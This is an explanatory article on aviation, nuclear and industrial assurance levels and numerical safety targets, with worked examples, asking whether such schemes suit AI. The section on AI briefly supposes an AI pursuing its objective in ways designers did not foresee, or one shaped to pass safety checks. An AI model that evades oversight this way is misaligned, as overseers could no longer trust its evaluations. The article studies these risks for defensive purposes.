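# Graded assurance levels and numerical safety targets as models for AI safety

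## What assurance levels and numerical safety targets are

Engineers and regulators use assurance levels and numerical safety targets to match the care they take with a system to the harm its failure could do. An assurance level is a grade that determines how much development, testing and review work a system must receive. A numerical safety target is an upper limit on how often a given kind of harm may occur. Aviation regulators use both. Nuclear regulators in several countries set numerical limits on reactor accidents, while standards for industrial machinery and computer security rely mainly on grades. More recently, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have written their own graded schemes. Whether either approach can work for AI depends partly on how well it has worked in other fields.

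### Hazards, failures and rates

A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump that runs at the wrong dosage rate, which could easily harm a patient even if it hasn't yet. Safety engineers trace a hazard like this back to the faults that could cause it, down to a sticking valve or a broken resistor, and then add controls such as backups until the risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adopts the standard definition of risk, which combines severity, or how bad the harm would be, with probability. A nuisance that happens every week can therefore, in principle, carry the same risk as a disaster that happens once a century.

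Aviation has a stricter vocabulary. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote for makers of large airliners, defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. An error is a mistake made by a pilot or mechanic in service, or by an engineer in the requirements, design or code. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures, and this distinction affects which hazards anyone can quantify. A failure condition is a situation that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to, judged by its effect on the airplane, the people aboard or anyone else. The FAA sorts failure conditions by the severity of that effect into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure condition causes two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane.

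A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as an hour of flight or a year of reactor operation. For a device that sits idle until needed, such as an emergency shutdown, engineers use the probability of failure per demand. Aviation's best-known figure is 10^-9 per flight hour, the most that FAA guidance allows for a catastrophic failure condition. That is one occurrence in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

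No aircraft flies a billion hours, so the FAA defines the figure as an average over a fleet. It is the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur during the operating lives of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. The figure applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness assumes that a typical large aircraft has a hundred conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so the combined limit is one accident in ten million hours.

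### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a required property. A system may be safe before anyone has good grounds to believe it is, and passing every review does not rule out a fatal fault. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Its assurance levels grade the auditor's confidence, which differs slightly from how engineers use the term. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes one way to separate a claim from the confidence in it. An engineer can make an absolute claim, such as that the system has no faults, and then state how probable it is that the claim is true.

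Engineers often set out their grounds for confidence in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The use matters because, as McDermid and colleagues point out, the same humanoid robot needs different controls in a care home, where it handles frail people, and in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff. According to Feakins and colleagues, British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They stress that a proper safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They worry about "paper safety", where the document serves only to approve a decision that managers have already made.

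### What a target limits and what a level requires

Numerical targets and assurance levels require different kinds of evidence. Checking whether an aircraft type meets a target of 10^-9 per hour means counting events or calculating a rate. Checking whether software meets its level means confirming that the developers did the listed work, such as tracing each requirement into the code and testing to a specified depth. Developers can do all of that work without estimating how often the software will fail. A plant can also stay within its target for decades without anyone having followed a graded scheme.

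The main graded schemes are the four safety integrity levels (SILs) for functions that keep machinery and plants safe, the five design assurance levels (DALs) for aircraft software and electronics, and the seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) for security products. The main numerical targets are aviation's limits on the probability of failure per flight hour and the nuclear limits on core-damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's core overheats and is severely damaged.

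Aviation needs both assurance levels and numerical targets because parts and designs fail differently. Parts wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure on large samples and combine into a figure for the whole system. A design mistake has no such rate, because it is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure only under certain conditions. The FAA therefore offers its probability figures only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", and it considers numerical estimates of crew and maintenance errors infeasible for now.

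Engineers traditionally caught design errors by exhaustive testing and direct inspection. These methods still work for simple equipment, but in a complex or highly integrated system, nobody can list all the states the system might enter, or there are too many tests to run. FAA guidance lets manufacturers use development assurance instead, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected their errors. The required rigor depends on how badly a malfunction could affect the airplane.

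The FAA also warns that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated probability of 10^-9 is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. The 10^-9 target is therefore a guideline for one part of the analysis, and much of the confidence in an airliner's software has to come from the graded assurance work.

### The inference from severity to failure rate

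Three steps connect the harm a system could do to the belief that it will rarely do it:

1. Severity fixes the level. The worse the possible harm, the higher the grade.
2. The level fixes the work. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, the top level carries 71 objectives and the lowest level with any carries 26.
3. Engineers and regulators assume that the work yields a failure rate low enough for the severity.

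A regulator can set the assurance level for each degree of severity and the work required at each level, and an auditor can check that a developer complied. But the assumption that this work yields a low failure rate is empirical. It could be false even if every developer followed every rule, so it has to be tested against evidence.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains why the step from assurance to a low failure rate is not obvious. Most software assurance is static. Reviewers read requirements, specifications and code, and check that each follows from the one before. Software fails only when it runs, and reading it does not measure how often it will fail. The reviews also can't be judged by the faults they find, because nobody expects reviews of critical software to find any, and finding some would cast serious doubt on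 the development process. The reviews provide confidence that faults are rare, from which people infer that failures will be rare too. Rushby and colleagues call this a "purported relationship" and ask how anyone could quantify it.

Their answer is to treat the extra work at higher levels as raising the probability that the software contains no relevant faults at all. Software without faults does not fail, so the whole probability of failure comes from the other case:

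P(failure on a demand) = P(software is faulty) × P(failure on a demand, if faulty)

Suppose the assessors are 99 percent confident that a program has no faults, and a faulty version would fail once in a thousand demands. The overall probability of failure on a demand is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. If a higher assurance level justified 99.9 percent confidence, the figure would drop to one in a million. This is a sensible account of how the levels might work, but it depends on whether the 99 percent confidence is justified. Rushby and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis. They proposed testing it by, among other things, asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that had met a given group of objectives might ever fail because of a flaw those objectives cover.

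McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, is more pessimistic about checking the assumption directly and calls safety standards an "unplanned experiment". A finished product's safety also depends on the skill of its engineers and managers and on their tools, so the standard's contribution is very hard to isolate. Standards also come out of a social process, do not describe any company's actual practice, and leave much to interpretation.

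McDermid therefore suggests the narrower question of whether higher levels in a scheme reduce uncertainty more than lower ones. He speculates, without offering data, that some schemes would fail even this test, and names EN 50128, the European standard for railway software, as an example. He also usefully separates uncertainty about whether a system meets its requirements from uncertainty about whether those requirements cover everything dangerous. Checking code against its requirements helps with the first but does little about hazards the requirements omit.

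### Why AI raises the question

In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they stay within that limit. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared these sectors with AI and found that AI safety rested mainly on developers' voluntary commitments at the time. They recommend borrowing from these sectors. How much to borrow depends on how much assurance AI needs, and people disagree sharply about that.

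One camp takes its standard from computer security. Engineers ordinarily think about how to make a thing work, while what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset means thinking about how someone could make it fail. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* applies this mindset to AI, on the grounds that a system smarter than its designers may pursue its objective in ways they didn't foresee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, made the case at length in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the professional wants the same caution wherever a complex system must withstand strong optimization pressure, because searching a vast space of possibilities pushes the system into strange states that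 nobody planned for.

This camp wants assurance against failures that an intelligent adversary could find. A failure rate is poorly suited to that because it describes failures that occur by chance, whereas an adversary searches for one that works. The FAA makes a similar distinction, in that the external events in its definitions include gusts, lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage. Learning from experience may also be harder. *Security Mindset*, written by a security practitioner, says the software industry needed a long time and many examples to understand the correct fix for one common class of web attack, and predicts that AI researchers will not get several real cases of each kind of failure.

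Critics reply that no field meets such a standard. The computer scientist James Mickens joked that everyone's adversary is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or not-Mossad (reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Mickens on Security*, 2015). A good password and some care with email will probably stop ordinary criminals, but nothing will stop Mossad. A reader who had worked in fraud prevention commented on the MIRI sequel that companies spend far less on security than experts would like, yet fraud makes up a tiny share of their costs each year and they stay in business. *Extreme Security*, a post about AI alignment, complains that researchers argue as if an imaginary supervillain had designed the AI to pass their checks, whereas people doing practical security consider which opponent they are likely to face.

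The fraud example is of limited use for AI because it depends on small losses that a bank can refund, while the people most worried about AI have irreversible harm in mind. *Extreme Security* also concedes that its argument is fragile because it relies on assumptions about how advanced AI will arrive.

Graded schemes look attractive because they demand rigor in proportion to risk. *Assurance 2.0* observes that not every system needs the highest level. Feakins and colleagues suggest that AI Safety Levels, Anthropic's graded sets of safeguards tied to model capability, may be a counterpart to SILs, though they also mention long-standing reservations about SILs.

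However, a graded scheme applied honestly to the worst AI risks might require nearly as much assurance as the security mindset does. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that threats to human existence would call for "massive assurance" even if their probability were low. They also note that when a system has a specific purpose, engineers can use it to identify the hazards and derive the level of assurance the system needs.

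### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether graded work delivers low failure rates, but none is enough alone. Statisticians can calculate how much failure-free use is needed to support a given rate, and so whether anyone could confirm a figure like 10^-9 by testing before a system enters service. That calculation doesn't show whether a particular system meets the figure. Experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the work. Researchers have programmers build the same thing under stricter and looser methods, then count the faults. But the programs are usually small, and a count of faults doesn't directly give a rate of disasters.

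Operating records provide evidence on a larger scale than experiments do. Airliners and reactors have run long enough for accident counts to show whether an industry stayed near its targets, but those counts reflect training, maintenance, regulation and luck as well as the assurance work. Accident and security investigations cover fewer cases in more detail. When a certified product fails, investigators can find out whether someone misjudged the severity, skipped the assurance work, or did all of it and still missed the fault.

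AI has much less operating history to draw on. Policy records show what developers promised at each tier and whether they kept those promises when a new model reached a capability threshold. This threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Risk estimates show how likely experts think various AI harms are and how widely they disagree, which matters for setting a numerical limit and checking whether a developer has met it.

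## How aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical targets

Aviation regulators based their numerical limit on the accident record of existing airliners. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its limits on the other risks that people living near a reactor already face. Both then divided an overall limit into smaller ones that engineers could check more easily.

### The derivation of 10^-9

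The limit of 10^-9 per flight hour goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. By the FAA's account, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours. It roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused 10 percent of those accidents, and so set one in ten million hours as the most it would accept from systems. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the total:

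10^-6 severe accidents per hour × 0.1 caused by systems ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10^-9 per hour for each condition

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, gives the same derivation in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. EASA considers it reasonable that systems in new designs should not cause serious accidents more often than systems in older designs did. The target is therefore based on the record of earlier aircraft, not on a judgment about how many deaths the public would accept.

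EASA describes the assumption of a hundred failure conditions as arbitrary. Regulators needed a number because without one, engineers would have to analyze all of an aircraft's systems together before anyone could tell whether it met the overall limit. With a fixed share for each condition, the team that designs the brakes can finish its calculation without waiting for the team that designs the autopilot. However, the overall limit holds only if the count is about right. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended accident rate. In practice, many conditions probably fall well below their limits, which would lower the total.

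The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the values since, because it considers aircraft certified this way to have been acceptably safe in service. That claim can be checked against accident records.

### Severity and allowed probability

The FAA and EASA apply the same principle to less severe failure conditions, which may occur more often. The FAA's current limits are:

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability, in words | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
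| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | About 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10^-7 or less |
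| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 10^-9 or less |

From minor upward, each step in severity cuts the allowed probability by a factor of 100. A condition counts as extremely remote if it may occur a few times in the life of all airplanes of a type, and as extremely improbable if engineers should not expect it to occur at all. Suppose a type has 1,000 airplanes and each flies 60,000 hours. At 10^-9 per hour, a given catastrophic condition would have about a 6 percent chance of occurring in that fleet, which fits the definition of extremely improbable. But a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, would cause about six accidents.

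The limits are also approximate. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. It does not require a calculation for minor conditions.

The FAA and EASA both require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. Engineers generally have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight. The Concorde standard originally relied on this rule so heavily that it set a numerical limit only on the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions, not on each one.

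The FAA also limits hidden failures, because a backup that has broken unnoticed offers no protection. It gives the example of a hypothetical system in which seven combinations of failures could cause a catastrophe. Their combined probability is about 0.9 × 10^-9 per flight hour, which is within the target. The design still does not comply, because one part can stay broken for 1,000 hours before anyone checks it. This gives a 0.4 percent probability that the part has already failed when the crew needs it, which is above the FAA's limit of 0.1 percent.

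The 10^-9 figure appears in FAA guidance, not in law. The US regulation requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A manufacturer may follow the guidance or use another method that the FAA accepts. EASA also says its guidance is not mandatory, although it puts the 0.1 percent limit on hidden failures in the requirement itself. In practice, the figure is more binding than its legal status suggests, because a manufacturer that departs from the guidance has to persuade the regulator that its own method is good enough.

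### The US nuclear safety goals

The NRC published a first policy statement on safety goals in 1983, evaluated it, and issued the final version in 1986. Its principle was that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks that people face. The NRC expressed this in two numerical objectives:

- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
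- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Americans faced an annual risk of roughly 5 in 10,000 for accidental death and roughly 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancer. Taking 0.1 percent of each gives annual probabilities of 5 × 10^-7 for prompt death and 2 × 10^-6 for fatal cancer. The choice of 0.1 percent was a judgment, and many industry commenters at the time thought 1 percent was more appropriate.

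These objectives are difficult to apply to a particular plant because an analyst would have to estimate how much radiation escapes, which way the wind blows, how quickly people leave and what the dose does to them. The NRC therefore also uses two limits on the plant itself: about 10^-4 per reactor-year for core damage and about 10^-5 for a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can get to safety. Neither limit was in the 1986 statement. The Commission endorsed the core-damage figure in 1990, and the release figure entered NRC guidance in 1998.

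The plant limits ensure that the health objectives are met only under assumptions about containment, population and evacuation. If a large early release happens at most once in 100,000 reactor-years, the risk of prompt death stays below 5 × 10^-7 as long as the release kills fewer than 5 percent of the people nearby. If core damage happens at most once in 10,000 reactor-years, the accident risk of fatal cancer stays below 2 × 10^-6 as long as core damage gives each person nearby less than a 2 percent chance of dying of cancer. These conditions might not hold for a reactor in an unusual place, which could then exceed the risk objectives even though it met the plant limits.

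The 1986 statement was a policy, not a regulation, so operators do not have to meet its goals as a condition of their licenses. A plant whose risk exceeds the goals does not break the law for that reason alone. But the NRC built the goals into its guidelines for analyzing backfits, which are safety improvements it orders at plants it has already licensed. The goals have therefore affected what existing plants have to do.

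### Calculating the probability of an accident

Engineers can't measure a core-damage frequency of 10^-4 at a single plant, so they calculate it with probabilistic risk assessment. This method splits an accident into events common enough to have known rates and combines their probabilities. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They use event trees to follow a disturbance, such as a power cut, through each safeguard that might stop it from becoming an accident.

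Consider a reactor that needs electricity to cool its core, with invented figures throughout. It loses power from the grid once in ten years. It has two diesel generators, and either one can supply enough power. A generator fails to start if its battery is flat (probability 0.004), its fuel pump jams (0.003) or it is out of service for repairs (0.003). Any one of these is enough, so the fault tree joins them with an "or" and the probabilities add up to about 0.01. The plant loses emergency power only if both generators fail. The tree joins those two failures with an "and", and if they are independent, the probabilities multiply:

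0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The event tree puts this result into a sequence. After the grid fails and both generators fail to start, the operators have a few hours to restore power, and they fail one time in ten. The frequency of core damage by this route is then:

0.1 per year × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10^-6 per year

A full assessment adds up the frequencies of many such sequences. This one's frequency would be only 1 percent of a core-damage limit of 10^-4.

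But the multiplication assumed that the generators fail independently. Suppose instead that 5 percent of generator failures have a common cause that disables both machines, such as a flood or a batch of bad fuel. The probability that both fail becomes:

(0.05 × 0.01) + (0.95 × 0.01)^2 = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059

Core damage by this route is now almost six times as likely, at 5.9 × 10^-6 per year, although each generator is as reliable as before. A third generator would reduce the risk a hundredfold if all failures were independent, but by only about 15 percent if the common cause disables all three. Nearly all the remaining risk then depends on the 5 percent figure. That figure is much harder to estimate than how often a battery goes flat, because events that disable several machines at once are rare.

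The FAA counts any set of failures that engineers cannot show to be independent as a single failure. If one leaking pipe could disable two backup systems, losing both counts as one failure, and a single failure generally must not be able to cause a catastrophe. To find such links, the FAA expects manufacturers to check what sits close together in each zone of the airplane, what outside events such as fire or a burst tire could damage, and whether an error in specification, manufacture or maintenance could affect several parts at once. This is a sensible defense against multiplying failure probabilities as if the failures were independent, but it only works for the links that engineers think of.

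### International goals and Britain's tolerability bands

In 1988, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposed safety goals for all countries. It recommended a frequency of severe core damage below about 10^-4 per reactor-year for existing reactors and no more than about 10^-5 for future reactors, whose designs can still be improved. It also said that accident management should make large releases requiring a rapid off-site response at least ten times rarer than core damage. The goals are advisory, and each country decides what to adopt. Many national regulators have made core-damage frequency their main numerical goal.

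After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant, the Health and Safety Executive, then Britain's safety regulator, published a framework in 1988 that uses three bands of risk instead of a single limit. Under this framework, a risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 per year for a member of the public is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. For workers, the limit is about 1 in 1,000 per year. Below about 1 in a million per year, the risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not normally press for further reductions. Between these levels, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

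The duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable matters more than the boundaries between the risk bands. The duty is law under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, while the bands are guidance on how to apply it. An operator in the middle band is below the upper limit but must still add a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The American health objectives, at 5 × 10^-7 and 2 × 10^-6 per year, are close to Britain's broadly acceptable line and far below its unacceptable one. This gap doesn't make American policy a hundred times stricter, because the British upper line marks what the regulator will refuse, while the American objectives are what the NRC hopes to achieve. Comparing numerical limits across countries or industries therefore requires knowing whether each number is a threshold for refusal or a goal.

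### What the US rule changes of 2025 and 2026 did to the goals

In March 2026, the NRC published a licensing framework called Part 53. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, it is an alternative to two older frameworks the agency developed for conventional water-cooled reactors, and it followed partly from a 2019 act of Congress. Part 53 requires applicants to assess their plant's overall risk using what the NRC calls a comprehensive risk metric. They must also set an objective for that metric, but Part 53 doesn't prescribe the number.

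Part 53 makes the 1986 goals optional. In response to public comments, the NRC (2026) wrote that the rule requires neither the two health objectives nor the broader principles behind them. Applicants may still use them to comply, follow the older practice of using core damage and large early release, or propose something else. Two commenters noted that the Commission had decided in 2024 not to write the health objectives into the rule.

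Some commenters wanted a fixed number. One warned that a requirement without one would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Another predicted that applicants would use the health objectives anyway, because the existing metrics took years to develop and no company could win approval for a new one within a single application. This commenter also argued that the rule would hold similar applicants to different standards. Others wanted more freedom, including one who said the health objectives were unnecessary if an applicant could show that an accident would expose people at the site boundary to less than 1 rem of radiation.

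The NRC replied that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough". It also pointed out that core damage may have no clear meaning in some new designs, such as molten salt reactors. That is a good reason not to require a core-damage limit for every design, but the health objectives concern people near the plant, so they make sense for any reactor. The complaint about unequal standards also seems justified. If two companies propose different objectives, NRC staff will need a benchmark to decide whether each is strict enough. The agency plans to issue guidance on this.

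Part 53 does set a binding limit on how much harm a specified accident may do, though not on how often accidents may happen. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes a dose limit of 25 rem near the plant for design-basis accidents, a defined set of accidents that the plant's safety equipment must be able to handle.

A larger rewrite of the NRC's rules began with Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, which directed the agency to modernize them and license reactors faster. In October 2026, the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants reuse safety evidence from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorized. The rule sets no new risk limit. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported a broader proposal that would revise licensing and oversight for existing and new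 plants and rely more on risk assessment.

Another proposal could indirectly affect the goals. The NRC wants to remove the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation rules while leaving the dose limits unchanged, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The phrase sets a requirement similar to the British duty to keep reducing risk below the limit. The NRC is also reconsidering its use of the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. Estimates of cancer deaths near a plant depend heavily on that assumption. If analysts replaced it with one that treats low doses as less harmful, the same reactor would appear to meet the unchanged 0.1 percent cancer objective by a wider margin.

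## How engineering and security standards turn levels into required work

Design mistakes have no measurable failure rate, so graded standards address them by prescribing work. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic systems that keep plants and machinery safe. DO-178C covers aircraft software, and Common Criteria covers the security of computer products. The three standards assign levels in different ways, and only IEC 61508 attaches a failure rate to each level.

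### IEC 61508 and safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions, not whole plants. A safety function is a specific action that prevents or limits an accident, such as closing a fuel valve when a boiler gets too hot. It usually needs a sensor, a controller that runs software, and something that acts, such as the valve. Each safety integrity level (SIL) allows a range of dangerous failure rates:

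| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Factor by which the function cuts risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The per-demand figures and the risk factors apply to functions needed at most once a year, according to a manual from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. The hourly figures apply to functions that operate more often or continuously, such as a speed limiter on a machine. The two scales roughly agree because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. A function that is needed once a year and fails once in 100 demands will fail about once in 100 years, or roughly 10^-6 times per hour.

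To assign a SIL, engineers estimate how often the accident would happen without the safety function and compare that with the frequency they are willing to tolerate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chemical reactor overheats once in five years. An alarm tells the operators to cool it by hand, and they fail one time in ten. If the vessel then bursts, a quarter of the time someone is close enough to die. The frequency of a fatal accident is:

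0.2 per year × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005 per year

The company will tolerate such an accident once in 100,000 years, or 10^-5 per year. It plans an automatic shutdown, which may fail no more often than:

10^-5 ÷ 0.005 = 0.002 per demand

The shutdown has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, which puts it in SIL 2. Suppose an engineer then notices that the alarm and the shutdown use the same temperature sensor. A broken sensor would disable both, so the company should no longer count the operators as a separate protection. Without them, the accident frequency is 0.05 per year, and the shutdown may fail on at most 2 in 10,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. The level rose even though the harm is the same, because the engineers learned something about the rest of the plant. If they had missed the shared sensor, they would have done too little work on the shutdown.

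Companies often lack good figures for these estimates. In its guidance for process plants, IEC (2016) also describes a qualitative method called a risk graph. A team judges how severe the harm would be, how often people are present, whether they could escape and how often the plant will need the function. Each combination of answers corresponds to a SIL. This method is quicker, but the result depends on how the company calibrated the graph.

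Engineers can then calculate whether the hardware is good enough. A fault in idle equipment stays hidden until someone tests it, so a part that breaks between two tests stays broken, on average, for half the interval. Say the reactor's sensor, controller and valve together suffer 1.25 × 10^-6 hidden dangerous failures per hour, and technicians test them once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The probability that the shutdown fails when the reactor overheats is about:

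1.25 × 10^-6 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0055

This figure is within the SIL 2 range but misses the original target of 0.002. Each SIL spans a factor of ten, so equipment can qualify for the right level and still be too unreliable for a particular plant. Testing every three months would lower the figure to about 0.0014, which meets the target.

According to ABB, which sells industrial control systems, engineers have to check more than the calculated failure figure. They also have to check the system's architecture and its systematic capability, a grade for how well its makers guarded against design faults. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a manufacturer's guide to a related standard for machinery, shows how the architecture check works. When 90 to 99 percent of a subsystem's failures are either harmless or detected by the equipment, the subsystem is limited to SIL 2 if a single fault could disable it, and to SIL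 3 if it can survive one fault. An engineer therefore can't use an optimistic failure rate to justify leaving out a backup.

Software is treated differently. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains that software takes on the SIL of the safety function it helps to perform. If developers can't separate that part of the program from the rest, the rest takes on the same SIL. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 then lists techniques that it recommends or highly recommends, depending on the level. For example, it recommends static analysis, which examines code without running it, at SIL 1 and highly recommends it from SIL 2 upward. It highly recommends formal proof, which uses mathematics to show that a program meets its specification, only at SIL 4. Developers who skip a highly recommended technique have to justify the decision.

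They do not have to show that the finished software meets the failure rate its SIL requires. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd, because IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions. In the reactor example, hardware failures use up 0.0014 of the permitted 0.002, which leaves 0.0006 for everything else, including software. The company could use every recommended technique without learning whether its software fails less often than that. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases of anyone demonstrating the required software reliability to an assessor, although they think this should be routine.

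### DO-178C and the levels of aircraft software

In aviation, the level depends mainly on the severity of the failure conditions that the software could cause or contribute to. Ansys, which sells engineering software, explains that manufacturers work out the level using ARP4754A or its successor ARP4754B, which are guidelines for developing the aircraft and its systems. DO-178C then lists the objectives for each level:

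| Level | Most severe failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Parts of the code's structure that tests must cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
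| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

An objective is a result the developer must achieve, such as source code that complies with the detailed requirements. Objectives give developers more freedom than a list of techniques would, but under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a company that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level and produce the records to prove it. An independent check must be done by someone who did not produce the item, but that person can be a colleague from the same company.

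The largest step is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives. Level D requires developers to test the program against its high-level requirements, and Level C and above also require them to review the detailed requirements and the source code. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B: a stricter rule for test coverage, and a check of any machine code that can't be traced to the source code. Much of the extra rigor at Level A comes from requiring someone other than the developer to check the work for 12 more objectives.

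These numbers come from professional judgment, and nobody derived the 71 objectives by measuring how many faults each one removes. The US and European committee that updated the previous edition, DO-178B, considered the balance between effort and confidence about right, so it did not try to make compliance harder.

The added rigor at Level A includes a test coverage rule called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a true-or-false expression in the program, and its conditions are the simple true-or-false parts that make it up. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

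Consider the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing and could cause a crash if they opened in flight. In a simplified program, the spoilers deploy if:

armed AND (wheels spinning OR landing gear compressed)

Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Armed | Wheels spinning | Gear compressed | Spoilers should deploy |
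| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, and the outcome changes, so arming has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the landing gear.

Level C requires only that tests run every statement in the program. Test 1 could be enough, because it runs the instruction that deploys the spoilers. Level B also requires the decision to come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 achieve. Suppose a programmer has reversed the landing gear signal, so that the program treats gear hanging free in the air as compressed. Tests 1 and 2 would still pass. In test 3, the aircraft is on approach with the spoilers armed. This test would fail, because the faulty program would deploy them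 in flight.

MC/DC also requires relatively few tests. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests may be enough. However, MC/DC misses some faults. If the programmer had required exactly one of the two landing signals instead of at least one, all four tests would pass, yet the spoilers would stay down in an ordinary landing, when both signals are present. Developers would probably catch this mistake, because DO-178C also requires tests based on the requirements, and those would surely include an ordinary landing. But if the requirements themselves omitted a necessary fourth condition, such as engines at idle, MC/DC on the existing code would not reveal the omission.

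DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for that software, and that safety engineers cannot use the level in their calculations as they would a hardware failure rate.

Writing about DO-178B in *Taking Software Seriously*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2005) described the rules differently, saying that for the most critical systems, someone must demonstrate that the device running the software has no more than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the one-in-a-billion figure comes from the guidance on aircraft systems and applies to a whole failure condition, while DO-178C deals only with the software's part in it. Still, the device can't achieve that rate unless its software almost never fails, and compliance with DO-178C doesn't establish how often the software will fail.

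### Common Criteria and evaluation assurance levels

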